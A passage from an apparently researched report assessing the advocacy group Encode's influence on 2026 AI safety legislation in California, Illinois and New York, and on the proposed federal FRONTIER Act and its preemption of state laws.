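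McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee each appoint one of the commission's seven members. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), staff quoted Encode's request and wrote that he had made the change in response to it. They then quoted CalChamber's objections and suggested ways for him to meet those too. This is the best support for Tratten's phrase from people with no reason to flatter Encode, because staff treated the group's request as seriously as the objections of the state's main business lobby. The example is modest, though, since the amendment changed who appoints two members but not the commission's powers.

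Even that change may not be in the final law. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6 on August 30, and it became law under the title "Independent verification organizations", according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The new title does not mention a commission, so the Legislature may have removed the section on appointments. The July text would also have cancelled that section if another bill, AB 1709, created a different commission.

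### Encode's part in the bills of 2026

By 2026 Encode had a director of California policy in Sacramento, but it no longer sponsored the state's main proposal on AI audits. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that McNerney joined forces with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in June so that his standards would work alongside AB 1405, her bill to register AI auditors. AB 1405 became law on September 9, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. Encode does not appear to have taken a public position on it. Encode was one of several supporters that asked for stronger rules in SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots with no outside sponsor.

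The audit bills revived the idea of independent audits, which SB 53's sponsors had given up. But the bills' own supporters described the system of standards as voluntary, and committee staff noted in July that California did not yet require an independent audit of any AI system. Illinois adopted such a requirement first, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Starting in 2028, the largest developers will need an outside audit every year.

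Encode's claim to have helped pass that law is hard to confirm. The most detailed news report, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), does not mention Encode. It credits one advocate with helping to shape the bill, Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, which was Encode's partner on SB 53. The article may have left out other contributors, and Encode may have done a good deal in private. But OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, and only five senators and no House members voted against it, so it is hard to see which votes still needed winning.

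Wisor had mixed views on the law. He told Dougherty that the auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework. A company could follow a weak framework, pass its audit and still release something dangerous.

Encode may have had a larger effect because other states copied California's bill. Hochul based her rewrite of the RAISE Act on SB 53, and Illinois legislators modelled their bill on both. Any wording that Encode won in California therefore reached two other states, as did the concessions it accepted. But the size of this effect depends on how much Encode shaped SB 53.

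### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress may now replace all three laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Scott Peters, one of the eight House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, is also a sponsor, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

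The act would make frontier developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the act would also preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Encode does not appear to have published a position on the FRONTIER Act. It says it still runs a coalition against attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, which suggests it would oppose the act's preemption clause. But it may also have reason to support the act, which, unlike the 2025 moratorium, would replace the state laws with much of what Encode has campaigned for, including the outside review that was dropped from SB 53.

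Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the act preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The second objection should matter to Encode, since whistleblower protection was central to the bill it first sponsored in 2025. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November, with a possible floor vote in December.
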